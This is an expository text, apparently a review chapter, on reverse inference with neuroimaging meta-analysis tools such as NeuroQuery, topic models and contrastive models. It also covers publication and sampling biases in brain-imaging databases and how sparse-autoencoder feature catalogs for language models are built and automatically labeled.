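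In a second test, they compared each predicted map with the paper's own peaks and with those of another paper chosen at random. NeuroQuery's map was closer to the paper's own peaks more than 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. A full paper usually names the regions it reports, so part of this success probably comes from translating words like "insula" into coordinates. A query about a mental process may contain no such names, so the team also ran a version of the tests without anatomical terms.

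To test the model on new combinations of terms, NeuroQuery's developers picked 1,000 pairs of terms, removed every paper that mentioned both terms of a pair, and retrained the model. Its predictions for the missing combinations had a median correlation of 0.85 with the average density map of the removed papers. This is good evidence that adding the maps of separate terms often works, though the correlation may be high partly because some regions are active in most studies, whatever the topic. Adding maps can also fail, as in the map for "visual sentence comprehension", where the strong response of the primary visual cortex obscures the language areas.

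The main reason to use NeuroQuery is its performance on rare terms. To test this, the team deleted 13 common words, such as "language" and "reward", from more and more papers. For many terms, NeuroQuery could produce a map close to its original one when only about a dozen papers still contained the word, while Neurosynth typically needed hundreds. But this test is easier than mapping a truly rare concept, because deleting "language" from a paper leaves related words such as "sentence", which already have good maps. A truly rare concept may have no related words with good maps, as with "ADHD".

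NeuroQuery and Neurosynth mostly agree on common terms. Dockès and colleagues took the 200 Neurosynth maps with the most significant voxels, tested how well NeuroQuery's predictions separated those voxels from the rest, and found a median AUC of 0.90. They also used 19 reference maps that three of them had helped make earlier from complete brain images rather than peaks. Neurosynth lacked many of these maps' labels, so the team replaced the missing ones with terms it recognized. The median AUC was then 0.83 for Neurosynth and 0.88 for NeuroQuery. NeuroQuery's main advantage is therefore the wider range of questions a user can ask.

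### Why a predicted map is not a reverse inference

A NeuroQuery map predicts where a paper containing a given text would report peaks. Reverse inference goes in the opposite direction, from peaks to text. Neurosynth's association test and NeuroQuery's maps are easy to confuse because both use z-scores.

Neurosynth's z-scores come from a significance test, while NeuroQuery's are its prediction divided by the uncertainty of that prediction. NeuroQuery treats the query's term weights as exact, so the uncertainty doesn't include doubt about whether "face" was a reasonable substitute for "prosopagnosia". Users can set a cutoff of about 3 to find regions typical of a query, but Dockès and colleagues stress that no threshold on the map rejects a simple null hypothesis.

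NeuroQuery partly accounts for the base rate of activation. Its regression has an intercept, which is the baseline for each voxel, and its maps show only differences from that baseline. A region that every kind of study reports equally often will therefore not stand out. The NeuroQuery paper describes this as helpful but not a formal test of reverse inference. It gives the example of "interoception", for which the map highlights the insula because papers on interoception tend to report peaks there. This doesn't mean that interoception is the insula's only function. Maps for pain or disgust could highlight the same place, since each compares one topic with the baseline.

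Subtracting a base rate also gives different information from a Bayes factor. A simple example uses two voxels and the number of studies that report activation in each, instead of densities.

| | Studies of interoception | Other studies | Difference | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel in the insula | 40 percent | 30 percent | 10 points | 1.3 |
| Voxel elsewhere | 11 percent | 1 percent | 10 points | 11 |

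The increase is the same at both voxels, but activation at the second is much better evidence of interoception. NeuroQuery divides by the standard deviation, which would probably give the second voxel a higher value, because reports vary less where activation is rare. The result would still not be a Bayes factor, so a researcher could not combine it with a prior.

One advantage of the regression over testing terms separately is that it estimates the selected terms together, so the coefficient map for "pain" describes what the word adds when the paper's other words stay the same. This could help separate pain from emotion, which many of the same papers discuss. But ridge regression tends to split an effect between terms that nearly always occur together, so it can't fully separate their effects.

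### A topic model with an adjustable prior

The model of Rubin and colleagues can generate brain maps from text and text from brain maps. They trained it on the abstracts and activation peaks of about 11,400 studies from Neurosynth. It learned 200 topics, each of which pairs a set of words with matching areas in the left and right hemispheres. One topic, for example, links words about emotion to the amygdala.

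The model assumes that each paper is a mixture of topics. To generate a peak, it draws a topic from the mixture and then a location from that topic's areas. To generate a word, it draws a topic in proportion to how many of the paper's peaks came from it, and then a word from that topic's list. Training finds the topics that make the real papers most probable. About half of the 200 topics were clearly interpretable.

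To decode a peak, the model applies Bayes' theorem to the topics. Suppose, for simplicity, that only two topics cover a location. A language topic produces peaks there with probability 0.004 and a social topic with probability 0.002. If both topics are equally likely beforehand, the posteriors are 0.67 for language and 0.33 for social. If the experiment was about judging other people, a researcher might instead set the priors at 0.2 for language and 0.8 for social. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood then gives 0.0008 and 0.0016, which reverses the posteriors. Finally, the model converts the topic weights into a ranked list of words.

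By default, every topic has the same prior, which is 0.005 with 200 topics. These priors add up to 1, unlike Neurosynth's prior of 0.5 for every term, but they are no more realistic as base rates. Researchers also have little basis for estimating how common a statistical topic is. Rubin and colleagues therefore let the user "seed" the model with words or a brain map. The model decodes the seed first and uses the resulting topic weights as the prior for the real data.

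They tried this on a contrast between winning and losing in a gambling task from the Human Connectome Project, a large brain-imaging study. With equal priors, the model's top words included "visual" and "working memory", although "reward" seemed the obvious label. After they seeded the model with words about reward, "monetary" and "anticipation" rose to near the top, although neither was among the seeds. The same seeds made much less difference to a contrast between language and arithmetic. A prior should behave this way, and varying it shows researchers how much an interpretation depends on what they already believed.

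Context can also come from other active regions. For a single point where the left temporal and parietal lobes meet, the leading words included "reading" and "mentalizing" (thinking about other people's thoughts). Adding two points on the inner surface of the brain produced "self", "social" and "moral", while adding two points in the left temporal and frontal lobes instead produced words about language. A region with little selectivity can thus contribute to a more specific inference when combined with other active regions.

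The test of accuracy was less impressive. Rubin and colleagues had the model rank 1,000 common terms for each of 300 hand-labeled brain images. The human label had a median rank of 220, compared with an average of 442 when they shuffled the data. This is far better than chance, but for half of the images, at least 219 other terms ranked at least as high as the human label. Rubin and colleagues argue that some human labels are wrong, because an experiment may not engage the process its designers intended. This is plausible for the gambling task, which strongly activated visual areas, but it leaves the model's accuracy uncertain, because a mismatch could come from an error in either the label or the model.

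For whole-brain images, the model multiplies the topic probabilities at each voxel by the image's value there and adds up the results. Although the model uses Bayes' theorem, these scores aren't probabilities. Doubling every value in the image would double every score without changing the ranking. Rubin and colleagues thought that true probabilities would probably require retraining the model on a very large collection of complete images.

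Researchers nevertheless use the rankings to interpret their results. *Extended functional connectivity of convergent structural alterations among individuals with PTSD* ran the model with 200 topics to infer which mental processes were "most likely linked" with its regions, and reported the ten terms with the highest weights.

### Contrastive models and their retrieval scores

More recent tools replace word counts with language models and learn by matching. Ghayem, Meudec and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroConText*, use the language model Mistral-7B to convert a paper's text into 4,096 numbers, which can reflect the context of words as well as their frequency. They reduce the paper's density map to 512 numbers. Two small networks then place both in a shared space, where training pulls each text toward its own map and away from the maps of other papers. For the text tᵢ and map bᵢ of paper i,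 training increases this fraction:

exp(sim(tᵢ, bᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(tᵢ, bⱼ) / τ)

Here "sim" is the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and τ is a constant. The sum runs over all 125 papers in a training batch. The fraction resembles a posterior probability with an equal prior for each map, but the only alternatives are the other papers in the batch.

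In an earlier paper, also short-titled *NeuroConText*, Meudec, Ghayem and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 papers not used to train it. They gave it each paper's full text and had it rank all 1,000 maps. They also trained two conventional models on the same language-model data, without the contrastive step.

| Method | Right map in top 10 | Right map in top 100 | Right map beats a random one |
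|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 1 percent | 10 percent | 50 percent |
| Neural network | 11.4 percent | 39.4 percent | 74.1 percent |
| Ridge regression | 14.9 percent | 43.7 percent | 76.5 percent |
| NeuroConText | 22.6 percent | 57.8 percent | 84.2 percent |

NeuroQuery ranked the right map in the top 10 for 7 percent of the papers. About half of NeuroConText's advantage remains when plain ridge regression replaces contrastive learning, so that half probably comes from the language model and the larger set of training papers.

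Ghayem and colleagues found that although NeuroConText was better at matching, the maps it predicted from full papers were only about as good as those from NeuroQuery and Text2Brain, an older language-model tool. Its maps were worse than theirs when the models were given 196 short descriptions of contrasts. The researchers compared the strongest 5 percent of voxels in the predicted and real maps using the Dice score, which is 0 for no overlap and 100 percent for identical regions. Text2Brain scored 25 percent, NeuroQuery 23 and NeuroConText 15. NeuroConText's score rose to 21 percent when another language model, GPT-4o, first expanded each description into something like a full article, at the risk of inventing details.

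A retrieval score is weak evidence of a brain region's selectivity. A model can match a paper to its map using a combination of regions that aren't selective individually. It can also use region names in the text, or signs that the paper is about brain structure rather than a task. The score also depends on the other papers in the test set. If all 1,000 test papers were about working memory, finding the right map would be much harder, even though each region's selectivity would be the same.

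Ghayem and colleagues also claim that text-based models can recover activations missing from a paper's tables. They extracted the names of brain regions from each paper, matched 30 percent of them to standard atlases, and found that the predicted maps overlapped these regions more than the maps of reported peaks did. But the models made their predictions from the same text, and a paper may discuss a region because other researchers found activity there. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that the regions were active in the study itself.

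NeuroConText can also produce a statistical map by comparing the 200 studies that best match a query with all the rest. This resembles Neurosynth's association test but does not depend on exact words. However, as Ghayem and colleagues describe it, the retrieval step ranks studies by how well their brain maps fit the query. Selecting studies by their maps and then testing whether those maps differ from others is partly circular, so the test probably overstates significance.

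Some of these models are meant for decoding. NeuroVLM, presented in a Cognitive Neuroscience Society abstract, combines 27,000 activation maps with 27,000 publications and translates between maps and text in both directions. Peraza, Kent and colleagues (2025) built NiCLIP to predict text from brain maps and, according to its tutorial, trained it on about 23,000 articles. It scores a new map against tasks in the Cognitive Atlas, then uses a "noisy-OR" rule to pass the scores up to mental concepts and broader domains.

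In its basic form, a noisy-OR gives the probability that at least one of several independent causes is present. If two tasks that involve attention have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the probability for attention is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. Ten such tasks at 0.05 each would give 0.40. A concept can therefore score highly just because the Cognitive Atlas links it to many tasks, much as BrainMap's posteriors depend on how many labels its coders assign.

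A signed review of the preprint in *Open reviews* (2025) raises doubts about how to interpret NiCLIP's results. On the reviewer's reading, the older topic model put the correct task among its top four guesses 17.14 percent of the time, against 10.71 percent for NiCLIP. NiCLIP did better on domains than on tasks, but the reviewer suggests this may only be because there are fewer domains to choose from. With ten options, four random guesses would include the right one 40 percent of the time, and with 100 options only 4 percent. The reviewer asked for a comparison with shuffled data, which would show how much of the score is due to chance. The reviewer also asked whether some of the training papers reported results from the Human Connectome Project, which supplied the test maps. If they did, the model may have been trained on the results it was supposed to predict.

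## Sampling biases in the neuroimaging literature

The databases contain published results on topics that researchers chose to study. In 2006, Poldrack left open how this selection distorts estimates of selectivity. The distortion depends on which quantity a bias changes. The choice of topics sets P(label), the share of the database with a given label. Methods and publication habits change P(activation | label), and authors' vocabulary affects which studies get the label.

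### The choice of topics

Yarkoni found the word "motor" in about 18 percent of Neurosynth studies and "fear" in only 2 percent. Volunteers can easily tap a finger inside a scanner, but seriously frightening them is difficult and hard to justify, so the difference is a poor measure of how often people move or feel afraid in daily life.

BrainMap's mix of topics also depends on what its users want to pool. *Estimating the prevalence of missing experiments in a neuroimaging meta-analysis* (Samartsidis, Montagna and colleagues, 2020) reports that authors code about half of the data themselves. It suggests that the database's most notable bias might come from the topical or novel subjects that attract meta-analyses.

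A researcher can correct for an unrealistic P(label) by choosing a different prior. But the mix of topics also affects the Bayes factor, as with the hypothetical music experiments that lowered it for Broca's area. Similarly, a region can look selective for pain because few people have studied the other things that activate it.

### Experiments that found nothing

BrainMap does not record contrasts without significant activation, and researchers often leave them out of their papers, which is known as the file drawer problem. If a topic has many such contrasts, the database's estimate of P(activation | label) for that topic is too high.

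Samartsidis and colleagues used the contrasts recorded in BrainMap to estimate how many are missing. They counted the peaks in each of 16,285 contrasts from 3,492 papers. The median was 5, the mean 7.8 and the maximum 98. Many contrasts had only one or two peaks, which suggests that others had none. To estimate how many had none, the team fitted a probability distribution to these counts and extended it to zero.

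One of their two models was the negative binomial distribution, which has a mean μ and a parameter φ that is smaller when the counts vary more. It gives the probability of no peaks as:

P(0) = [φ / (μ + φ)]^φ

missing contrasts per 100 published = 100 × P(0) / (1 − P(0))

For example, with a mean of 8 and φ = 1, P(0) is 1/9, so there would be 12.5 empty contrasts for every 100 with peaks. The other model, the Delaporte distribution, has an extra parameter.

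To check the method, the team divided scans of 80 people from the Human Connectome Project into eight groups of ten and analyzed 86 contrasts in each group, which gave 688 small experiments. They discarded the experiments with no peaks and used the models to estimate how many they had discarded. The table shows the range of results from six random divisions of the 80 people.

| Type of threshold | Actually discarded | Negative binomial estimate | Delaporte estimate |
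|---|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 4–10 | 18–25 | 1–4 |
| Clusters of voxels | 144–153 | 148–167 | 58–106 |

The negative binomial model was accurate for clusters but estimated far too many missing experiments for single voxels. The Delaporte estimates were generally too low.

Samartsidis and colleagues drew five samples from BrainMap, each with one contrast per paper, because contrasts from the same paper are not independent. The negative binomial model estimated 11 to 12 missing contrasts per 100 published, and the Delaporte model estimated 7 to 11. The team cautiously summarized these estimates as at least 6 per 100. Their method assumes that only contrasts with no peaks go unpublished. It also can't distinguish contrasts that researchers never published from those mentioned in a paper but left out of BrainMap.

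Other researchers sometimes misquote the estimate. *Neural underpinnings of response inhibition in substance use disorders*, for instance, cites it as 6 to 30 percent of studies. Samartsidis and colleagues estimated missing contrasts, and they expected far fewer missing studies, because a paper contains 4.7 contrasts on average and can be published if any of them produces a significant result.

A file drawer of this size has little effect on estimates of selectivity. If 12 contrasts were missing for every 100 published on every topic, both probabilities in the Bayes factor would be too high by 12 percent, and their ratio would still be correct. A file drawer that varied by topic would make only a moderate difference. If 30 language contrasts were missing for every 100 published, compared with 6 per 100 on other topics, Poldrack's Bayes factor of 2.3 for Broca's area would fall to about 1.8.

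Nobody knows whether the share of results that go unreported differs much between mental processes such as pain and fear. Samartsidis and colleagues found similar shares for experiments with different purposes, such as studying disease or learning, except studies of gender effects. They did not compare mental processes.

### Testing a meta-analysis against missing studies

Adding an unpublished null result to an ALE meta-analysis changes nothing, because an experiment without peaks contributes a factor of 1 to ALE's formula. *Seeking Overlapping Neuroanatomical Alterations between Dyslexia and Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* therefore used a different method, PSI-SDM, to include nine null experiments from an earlier literature search.

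Acar, Seurinck and colleagues (2018) offer a partial solution in *Assessing robustness against potential publication bias in Activation Likelihood Estimation (ALE) meta-analyses*. They add artificial "noise studies" with peaks at random places in the gray matter, which raises the threshold that a real cluster has to pass. A cluster's fail-safe N is the largest number of noise studies that can be added with the cluster still passing the threshold.

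They tried this on 38 papers about finger tapping, whose peaks converged in ten clusters. Using an earlier, wider estimate of up to 30 missing experiments per 100, they decided that a robust cluster should stay significant after they added 11 noise studies. Nine of the ten clusters did, and the largest, around the left motor and sensory cortex, was still significant after they added 292.

The cluster that failed was in the right pars opercularis, a frontal area that Acar and colleagues associate with meaning and speech movements. Only six of the papers contributed to it. Weak clusters like this matter for reverse inference because they suggest that an area responds to tasks beyond those usually associated with it.

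A high fail-safe N can also be a warning, because a cluster that remains significant after hundreds of noise studies are added may depend on only a few real studies. Acar and colleagues cite simulations in which the two most influential experiments accounted for more than 60 percent of a significant cluster's ALE score.

*Identification of a diagnosis-selective neurobiological substrate for bipolar disorder, major depressive disorder* (2026), a meta-analysis covering 57,717 people, added random peaks to its comparison data as noise. It started with 6 percent noise, based on Samartsidis and colleagues' estimate, and then raised the amount to as much as 30 percent. This is a reasonable test of whether randomly missing data could change a result. But the random peaks are spread over the whole brain, so the test can't detect a bias toward reporting one particular region.

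### Small samples and strong stimuli

Most experiments are more likely to miss a real activation than to find nothing. According to *Cognitive neuroscience 2.0* (Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues, 2010), studies typically test 15 to 20 people and usually use a threshold of p < 0.001 or stricter, so many detect only a fraction of the true effects. This produces what the paper calls a "deceptive illusion" of selective activation.

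The size of this illusion depends on how strongly a task affects people. Researchers can induce pain reliably with a hot probe, whereas photographs may cause only mild fear. Suppose a region's average response is 0.8 standard deviations to the probe and 0.4 to the photographs. A study reports the region if its z-score exceeds 3.1 (p < 0.001). The z-score's mean is the average response multiplied by the square root of the number of volunteers, and its standard deviation is about 1.

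| Volunteers per study | Pain studies that report the region | Fear studies that report it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54 percent | 7 percent | 8 |
| 64 | nearly 100 percent | 54 percent | 1.8 |

If the database contained only studies of pain and fear, the ratio of their reporting rates would be the Bayes factor for pain. With 16 volunteers per study, a twofold difference in response becomes an eightfold difference in how often studies report activation, and the region looks highly selective. Some of the twofold difference may come from comparing strong pain with mild fear, and a more frightening task might remove it. Pooling more studies of 16 people would only make the misleading ratio more precise.

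Researchers have tested for publication bias by checking whether small studies report suspiciously strong or numerous results. An early analysis of 74 working memory studies, cited by Samartsidis and colleagues, used the highest test statistic each study reported in the frontal lobe and found evidence of bias. This evidence is only suggestive, because the highest of many noisy values tends to correspond to a larger estimated effect in a small sample even if researchers report all their results.

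Larger studies should also find more activations, because they can detect weaker effects. In *Potential Reporting Bias in fMRI Studies of the Brain*, David, Ware and colleagues compared sample sizes with the number of peaks in 1,788 datasets from 94 meta-analyses. Most of the studies had fewer than 40 participants.

*Evidence of Reporting Biases in Voxel-Based Morphometry (VBM) Studies* made the same comparison for 324 studies of differences in brain structure between patients and other people. The number of reported peaks rose by only 2 percent for every ten additional patients. Selective reporting by small studies could explain the small increase. But large studies could also be using stricter thresholds, and as effects become easier to detect, separate clusters can merge into one with fewer listed peaks.

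Lenient thresholds cause the opposite problem by adding false activations to the database. Samartsidis and colleagues point out that if nobody corrected for multiple tests, every contrast would have many peaks, so their model would estimate almost no missing experiments despite the additional false activations. Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues cite an estimate that about 15 percent of published peaks are false positives.

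Publishing peaks instead of whole images discards still more information. *Evaluating the methodological quality of coordinate-based meta-analyses* (2026) measured this loss by simulating meta-analyses of 10 to 20 studies. Some studies provided complete statistical maps, while the rest reported values only where p < 0.001. Each complete map contributed about four times more information than a study with only peaks.

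### Biases that comparison removes

The association test and the Bayes factor compare studies of one topic with the rest of the database. This removes a bias if it reduces the reported activations for every topic by the same proportion. If r is the share of true activations that reach the database, then:

observed Bayes factor = true Bayes factor × (r for the label / r for other studies)

Poor signal is one such bias. Air in the sinuses distorts the scanner's magnetic field, so fMRI often loses signal in the nearby orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. Air in the ear canals has a similar effect on the lower temporal lobes. If this halves the reported activations at a voxel, from 20 to 10 percent of pain studies and from 5 to 2.5 percent of other studies, the Bayes factor remains 4.

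But the loss makes the association harder to detect. In a database the size of Neurosynth, with 516 pain studies, the z-score would fall from 14.6 to about 10.2. A researcher who ranks regions by z-score would therefore underrate those with poor signal. The Bayes factor could also change if weak responses were more likely to disappear than strong ones.

Many scans also cut off the lower cerebellum. Comparison with other topics can largely correct for this if the scans for every topic cut it off equally often, but it cannot recover activations in a place that nobody scanned.

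Researchers may also have a reason to prefer certain regions. *What is the most interesting part of the brain?* (Behrens, Fox and colleagues, 2012) mapped how often each part of the brain is active in BrainMap. It then tested whether a study's activation pattern and keywords predicted its journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite the journal. The impact factor was about half as high for studies with activity in the least favored regions as for those with activity in the most favored. However, editors may prefer the topics of studies that activate certain regions, rather than the regions themselves.

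Authors have an incentive to look for activity in a fashionable region and to report it when they find it. If authors in every field overreport the region to the same degree, comparing fields removes the effect, but the effect remains in a map of raw activation frequency or a uniformity test for a single term.

Random false peaks affect every topic, but comparing activation rates doesn't fully cancel their effect, because they add to the true rates instead of multiplying them. If false peaks add 3 percentage points to both groups of studies, rates of 20 and 5 percent become 23 and 8 percent. The Bayes factor falls from 4 to 2.9, which makes the region look less selective than it is.

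### Expectations about one topic

Comparisons between topics fail when researchers treat a region differently depending on their topic. Many expect the amygdala to respond to fear, so they may test it separately in a region-of-interest analysis. This involves far fewer tests than searching the whole brain, so it allows a more lenient statistical threshold. Researchers studying arithmetic are less likely to test the amygdala this way.

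Imagine a database with 200 fear studies and 1,800 others. The amygdala responds equally often in both groups, and just as strongly.

| | Fear studies | Other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 200 | 1,800 |
| Response strong enough for the lenient threshold | 40 (20 percent) | 360 (20 percent) |
| Response strong enough for the whole-brain threshold | 20 (10 percent) | 180 (10 percent) |
| Reported if only fear researchers use the lenient threshold | 40 (20 percent) | 180 (10 percent) |

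If all researchers used the same threshold, the Bayes factor would be 1, and activation in the amygdala would be no evidence of fear. Because fear researchers use the lenient threshold, the Bayes factor is 2. With a prior of 0.5, this raises the posterior probability of fear from 0.50 to 0.67. An association test would give a z-score of about 4.3, which most researchers would consider convincing. In a database ten times as large with the same bias, the z-score would be about 13.6.

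BrainMap accepts only papers that searched the whole brain, so it should largely avoid the bias from papers that searched only selected regions. Neurosynth and NeuroQuery collect peaks from tables without checking which kind of analysis produced them. Whole-brain papers can also be biased, because researchers can change their methods until an expected activation appears. Samartsidis and colleagues call the effects of such changes "vibration effects" and did not include them in their model.

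Authors may also omit significant results that contradict their hypothesis or the existing literature. Samartsidis and colleagues noted that such omissions would not affect their estimate as long as the omitted contrasts had about as many peaks as the published ones. For selectivity, the location of the peaks matters more than their number. If researchers omit fear contrasts that activate other regions but not the amygdala, the published contrasts will exaggerate the link between the amygdala and fear.

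Yarkoni regards the worry that authors favor the activations they expect as legitimate but overstated. Some findings support this view. Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of emotion in which the amygdala was at least as active for disgust as for fear, despite its reputation as a fear center. Another found consistent activity in the hypothalamus and the periaqueductal gray, a small area of the brainstem, although human studies of emotion rarely discuss either. These results would be surprising if authors reported only what they expected.

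But this is evidence against an extreme bias, and the bias in the amygdala example is modest. The unexpected findings would still appear in the literature if fear researchers reported the amygdala twice as often as others did. A better test would be to calculate a region's Bayes factor once from whole-brain analyses alone and once with region-of-interest analyses included. A large difference would suggest that researchers' focus on the region accounts for part of its apparent selectivity.

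### Who the volunteers are

Volunteers in brain-imaging studies are often healthy young adults who live near a university. If this is equally true in studies of every topic, it doesn't favor one label over another. But the Bayes factor is then based on people like these, and the database can't be used to check whether it would be the same for children or people with little schooling.

A bias toward one topic can arise if studies of different topics recruit different kinds of people. If memory studies recruit many older people and reward studies recruit many teenagers, a comparison of the two topics is partly a comparison of age groups. Studies that mention pain may include patients with chronic pain, whose brains may differ from other people's even when they are not in pain. Researchers can use BrainMap's codes to restrict an analysis to healthy volunteers. This is harder with Neurosynth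 because its terms come from the text of papers.

### Labels and fashion

Authors change their words for a mental process over time, and even within one period they use several related words, such as the arithmetic terms that Dockès and colleagues compared. A fashionable term can cause two kinds of error, one much more harmful than the other.

Suppose 500 studies in a database of 10,000 are about some process. A voxel is active in 20 percent of these and 5 percent of the rest, which gives a Bayes factor of 4. If half of the 500 use an older word for the process, a search for the newer word misses them and counts them among the rest. They are such a small share of that group that the Bayes factor falls only to about 3.7. If all 500 use the newer word but 500 unrelated studies use it too, only half of the studies found are about the process. The activation rate among them falls to 12.5 percent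 and the Bayes factor to 2.5.

Both of these errors make a region look less selective, but a region can look more selective when researchers choose their words after seeing the scan. A researcher who finds unexpected activity in the insula may write in the abstract that the volunteers felt disgust, because other studies have linked the insula to disgust. Neurosynth could then count the paper as a disgust study with activation in the insula, even though the activation was the only evidence of disgust.

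A few such papers can noticeably raise the Bayes factor for a rare term. Suppose the insula is active in 20 of 100 real disgust studies and in 10 percent of a much larger number of other studies, so the Bayes factor is 2. Ten papers on other subjects then mention disgust only because their experiments showed activity in the insula. The database now has 30 activations among 110 "disgust" studies, and the Bayes factor rises to about 2.7. Comparison with other topics can't correct this, because the activation determined which of these ten papers received the label. BrainMap's coders can avoid the problem by labeling a contrast according to what the volunteers did rather than the paper's interpretation of the results.

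## How catalogs of language-model features are built

A catalog of language-model features can start from complete data, whereas neuroimaging databases depend on published studies. The catalog's builders run the model on a large amount of text and record every feature's value on every token, including zeros. But they still choose the text and which units get an entry.

### From neurons to features

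A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. The simplest catalog would have one entry for each neuron (a single unit that computes one number), but it would work badly. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they are active in very different contexts, so no short label fits all the passages in a neuron's entry.

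The usual explanation is superposition. A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept corresponds to its own combination of neurons, called a direction, and the directions overlap.

In a hypothetical model with two neurons and three concepts, French text produces activity in the direction (1, 0), legal text in the direction (0, 1) and chemistry text in the direction (0.6, 0.8). A chemistry passage of strength 5 sets the neurons to (3, 4). The first neuron would also have the value 3 on a French passage of strength 3, so its value alone is not enough to identify the concept.

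A sparse autoencoder looks for such directions without knowing the concepts in advance. It has an encoder, which turns the model's activity x into a list of feature values f(x), and a decoder, which uses those values to reconstruct the activity:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and there are many more features than numbers in x. The function σ sets low values to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to minimize a loss, which in many recent autoencoders is:

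loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds λ for each active feature, which keeps the description sparse.

Suppose an autoencoder has learned the three directions above, uses them in both the encoder and the decoder, and sets any value below 4.5 to zero. For a token with x = (3.1, 3.9), the encoder calculates 3.1 for French, 3.9 for law and 0.6 × 3.1 + 0.8 × 3.9 = 4.98 for chemistry. Only chemistry passes the threshold. The decoder returns 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (2.99, 3.98), with a squared error of 0.02. If λ is 0.1, the one active feature adds a penalty of 0.10, so the loss is 0.12. Using French and law instead would reconstruct the token perfectly, but the penalty for two active features would bring the loss to 0.20, so training pushes the autoencoder toward the single feature.

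The method works best when few concepts are present at once. For example, a French legal document in which both concepts have a strength of 5 would give x = (5, 5). The chemistry value would then be 7, so the chemistry feature would be active along with the other two, even though the document has nothing to do with chemistry.

Autoencoders differ in how they determine which features are active. Early ones penalized the sum of the feature values rather than the number of active features, so they also discouraged high values. TopK autoencoders keep only the K highest values on each token, so whether a feature counts as active depends partly on how strong the others are. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses a third type, JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature.

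McDougall and colleagues also penalized features for being active too often. With a strong enough penalty, they could eliminate every feature active on more than 10 percent of tokens. The low base rates in a catalog therefore result partly from how its builders trained the autoencoder, whereas neuroscientists cannot choose how often the anterior insula is active.

Some researchers question how much these features improve on neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that a model's existing units are almost as easy to interpret. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise". A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a sublayer's output from the sublayer's input instead of reconstructing its own input.

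### Scanning a corpus

Once they have an autoencoder, catalog builders choose a corpus and cut it into passages of equal length. They run the language model on each passage and apply the encoder to the model's activity at every token. Paulo and colleagues scanned 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a collection of web text, in passages of 256 tokens. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features, a scan of this size produces about 1.3 trillion values, though fewer than 60 per token are above zero.

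Splitting the corpus into short passages removes context that some features need to become active. In an autoencoder for the model Gemma 2 9B, 15 percent of the 131,000 features were never active during the scan. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, the share fell to 5 percent. A feature will also appear to do nothing if the corpus lacks its subject.

The encoder also loses information by setting weak values to zero, and the features never reconstruct the model's activity perfectly. Researchers can measure the loss by putting the reconstructed activity back into the model and checking how much worse it predicts text. The catalog doesn't describe the missing information, which may still affect what the model writes.

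The remaining record is still too large to display, so software summarizes it. One widely used program, Decode Research's *SAEDashboard* (2024), began as a copy of the feature pages that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, published for a small model with one layer. Such a page typically includes:

- **Activation density:** the share of scanned tokens on which the feature is active.
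- **Histogram:** how often the feature takes low, medium and high values. It does not show which tokens produced them.
- **Passages:** the text with the feature's highest values, and often samples from lower ranges. The software drops the rest.
- **Output words:** the tokens that the feature most directly makes more or less likely to come next. These come from the model's weights, not from the scan.

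Neuronpedia, the main website for pages on individual features, has one for feature 78329 in layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. The scan for that page covered 238,145 passages of 512 tokens, about 122 million tokens in all. The feature was active on 0.073 percent of the tokens (its density), or roughly 89,000. If the page displayed 40 of those 89,000 tokens in context, it would show less than 0.05 percent of them.

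Density is the feature's base rate of activation. The anterior insula's base rate is about a third, so its activation can at most triple a prior probability, whereas a feature with a density of 0.073 percent could multiply one by up to 1,370. But a low density doesn't make a feature selective, because its few activations could be on unrelated subjects.

These base rates also use different units, since one is a share of tokens and the other a share of studies. If the feature's activations were scattered independently, about 31 percent of the 512-token passages would contain at least one, which is close to the insula's rate. Activations probably cluster in fewer passages, but the right base rate still depends on whether the question is about a token or a whole document.

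### Automatic labels

Nobody can read the passages for millions of features, so catalog builders have a second language model write the labels. OpenAI researchers introduced this approach in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2. They showed GPT-4 passages on which a neuron was active and asked for a short explanation of that activity. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict the neuron's value on each token of other text. The researchers scored the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

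In 2024, the research organization Transluce trained an 8-billion-parameter model to describe the neurons of a language model. Its researchers generated several descriptions of each neuron, scored them by how well they predicted the neuron's activity on new text, and trained the model on the best ones. The model outperformed GPT-4o-mini at writing new descriptions.

By then, researchers were mostly labeling features instead of neurons. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated that labeling 1.5 million GPT-2 features with its own method would cost $1,300 using the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

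The label depends on which passages the second model sees. Paulo and colleagues, most of whom work at EleutherAI, gave Llama 3.1 70B 40 passages per feature, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked and their values listed. They compared three ways of choosing the passages:

| Passages | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Highest values only | A concise, specific label that may not fit weaker activations |
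| Random activations | A label that covers more varied text but may describe the strongest activations less well |
| Samples from each tenth of the range of activations | Sometimes a label too broad to be useful |

Similarly, a definition of "sport" based only on a few Olympic finals may leave out a game in the park.

A 32-token passage may also be too short to include the text that made a feature active. Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it follows no simple pattern. A label based only on that text would probably miss the feature's role.

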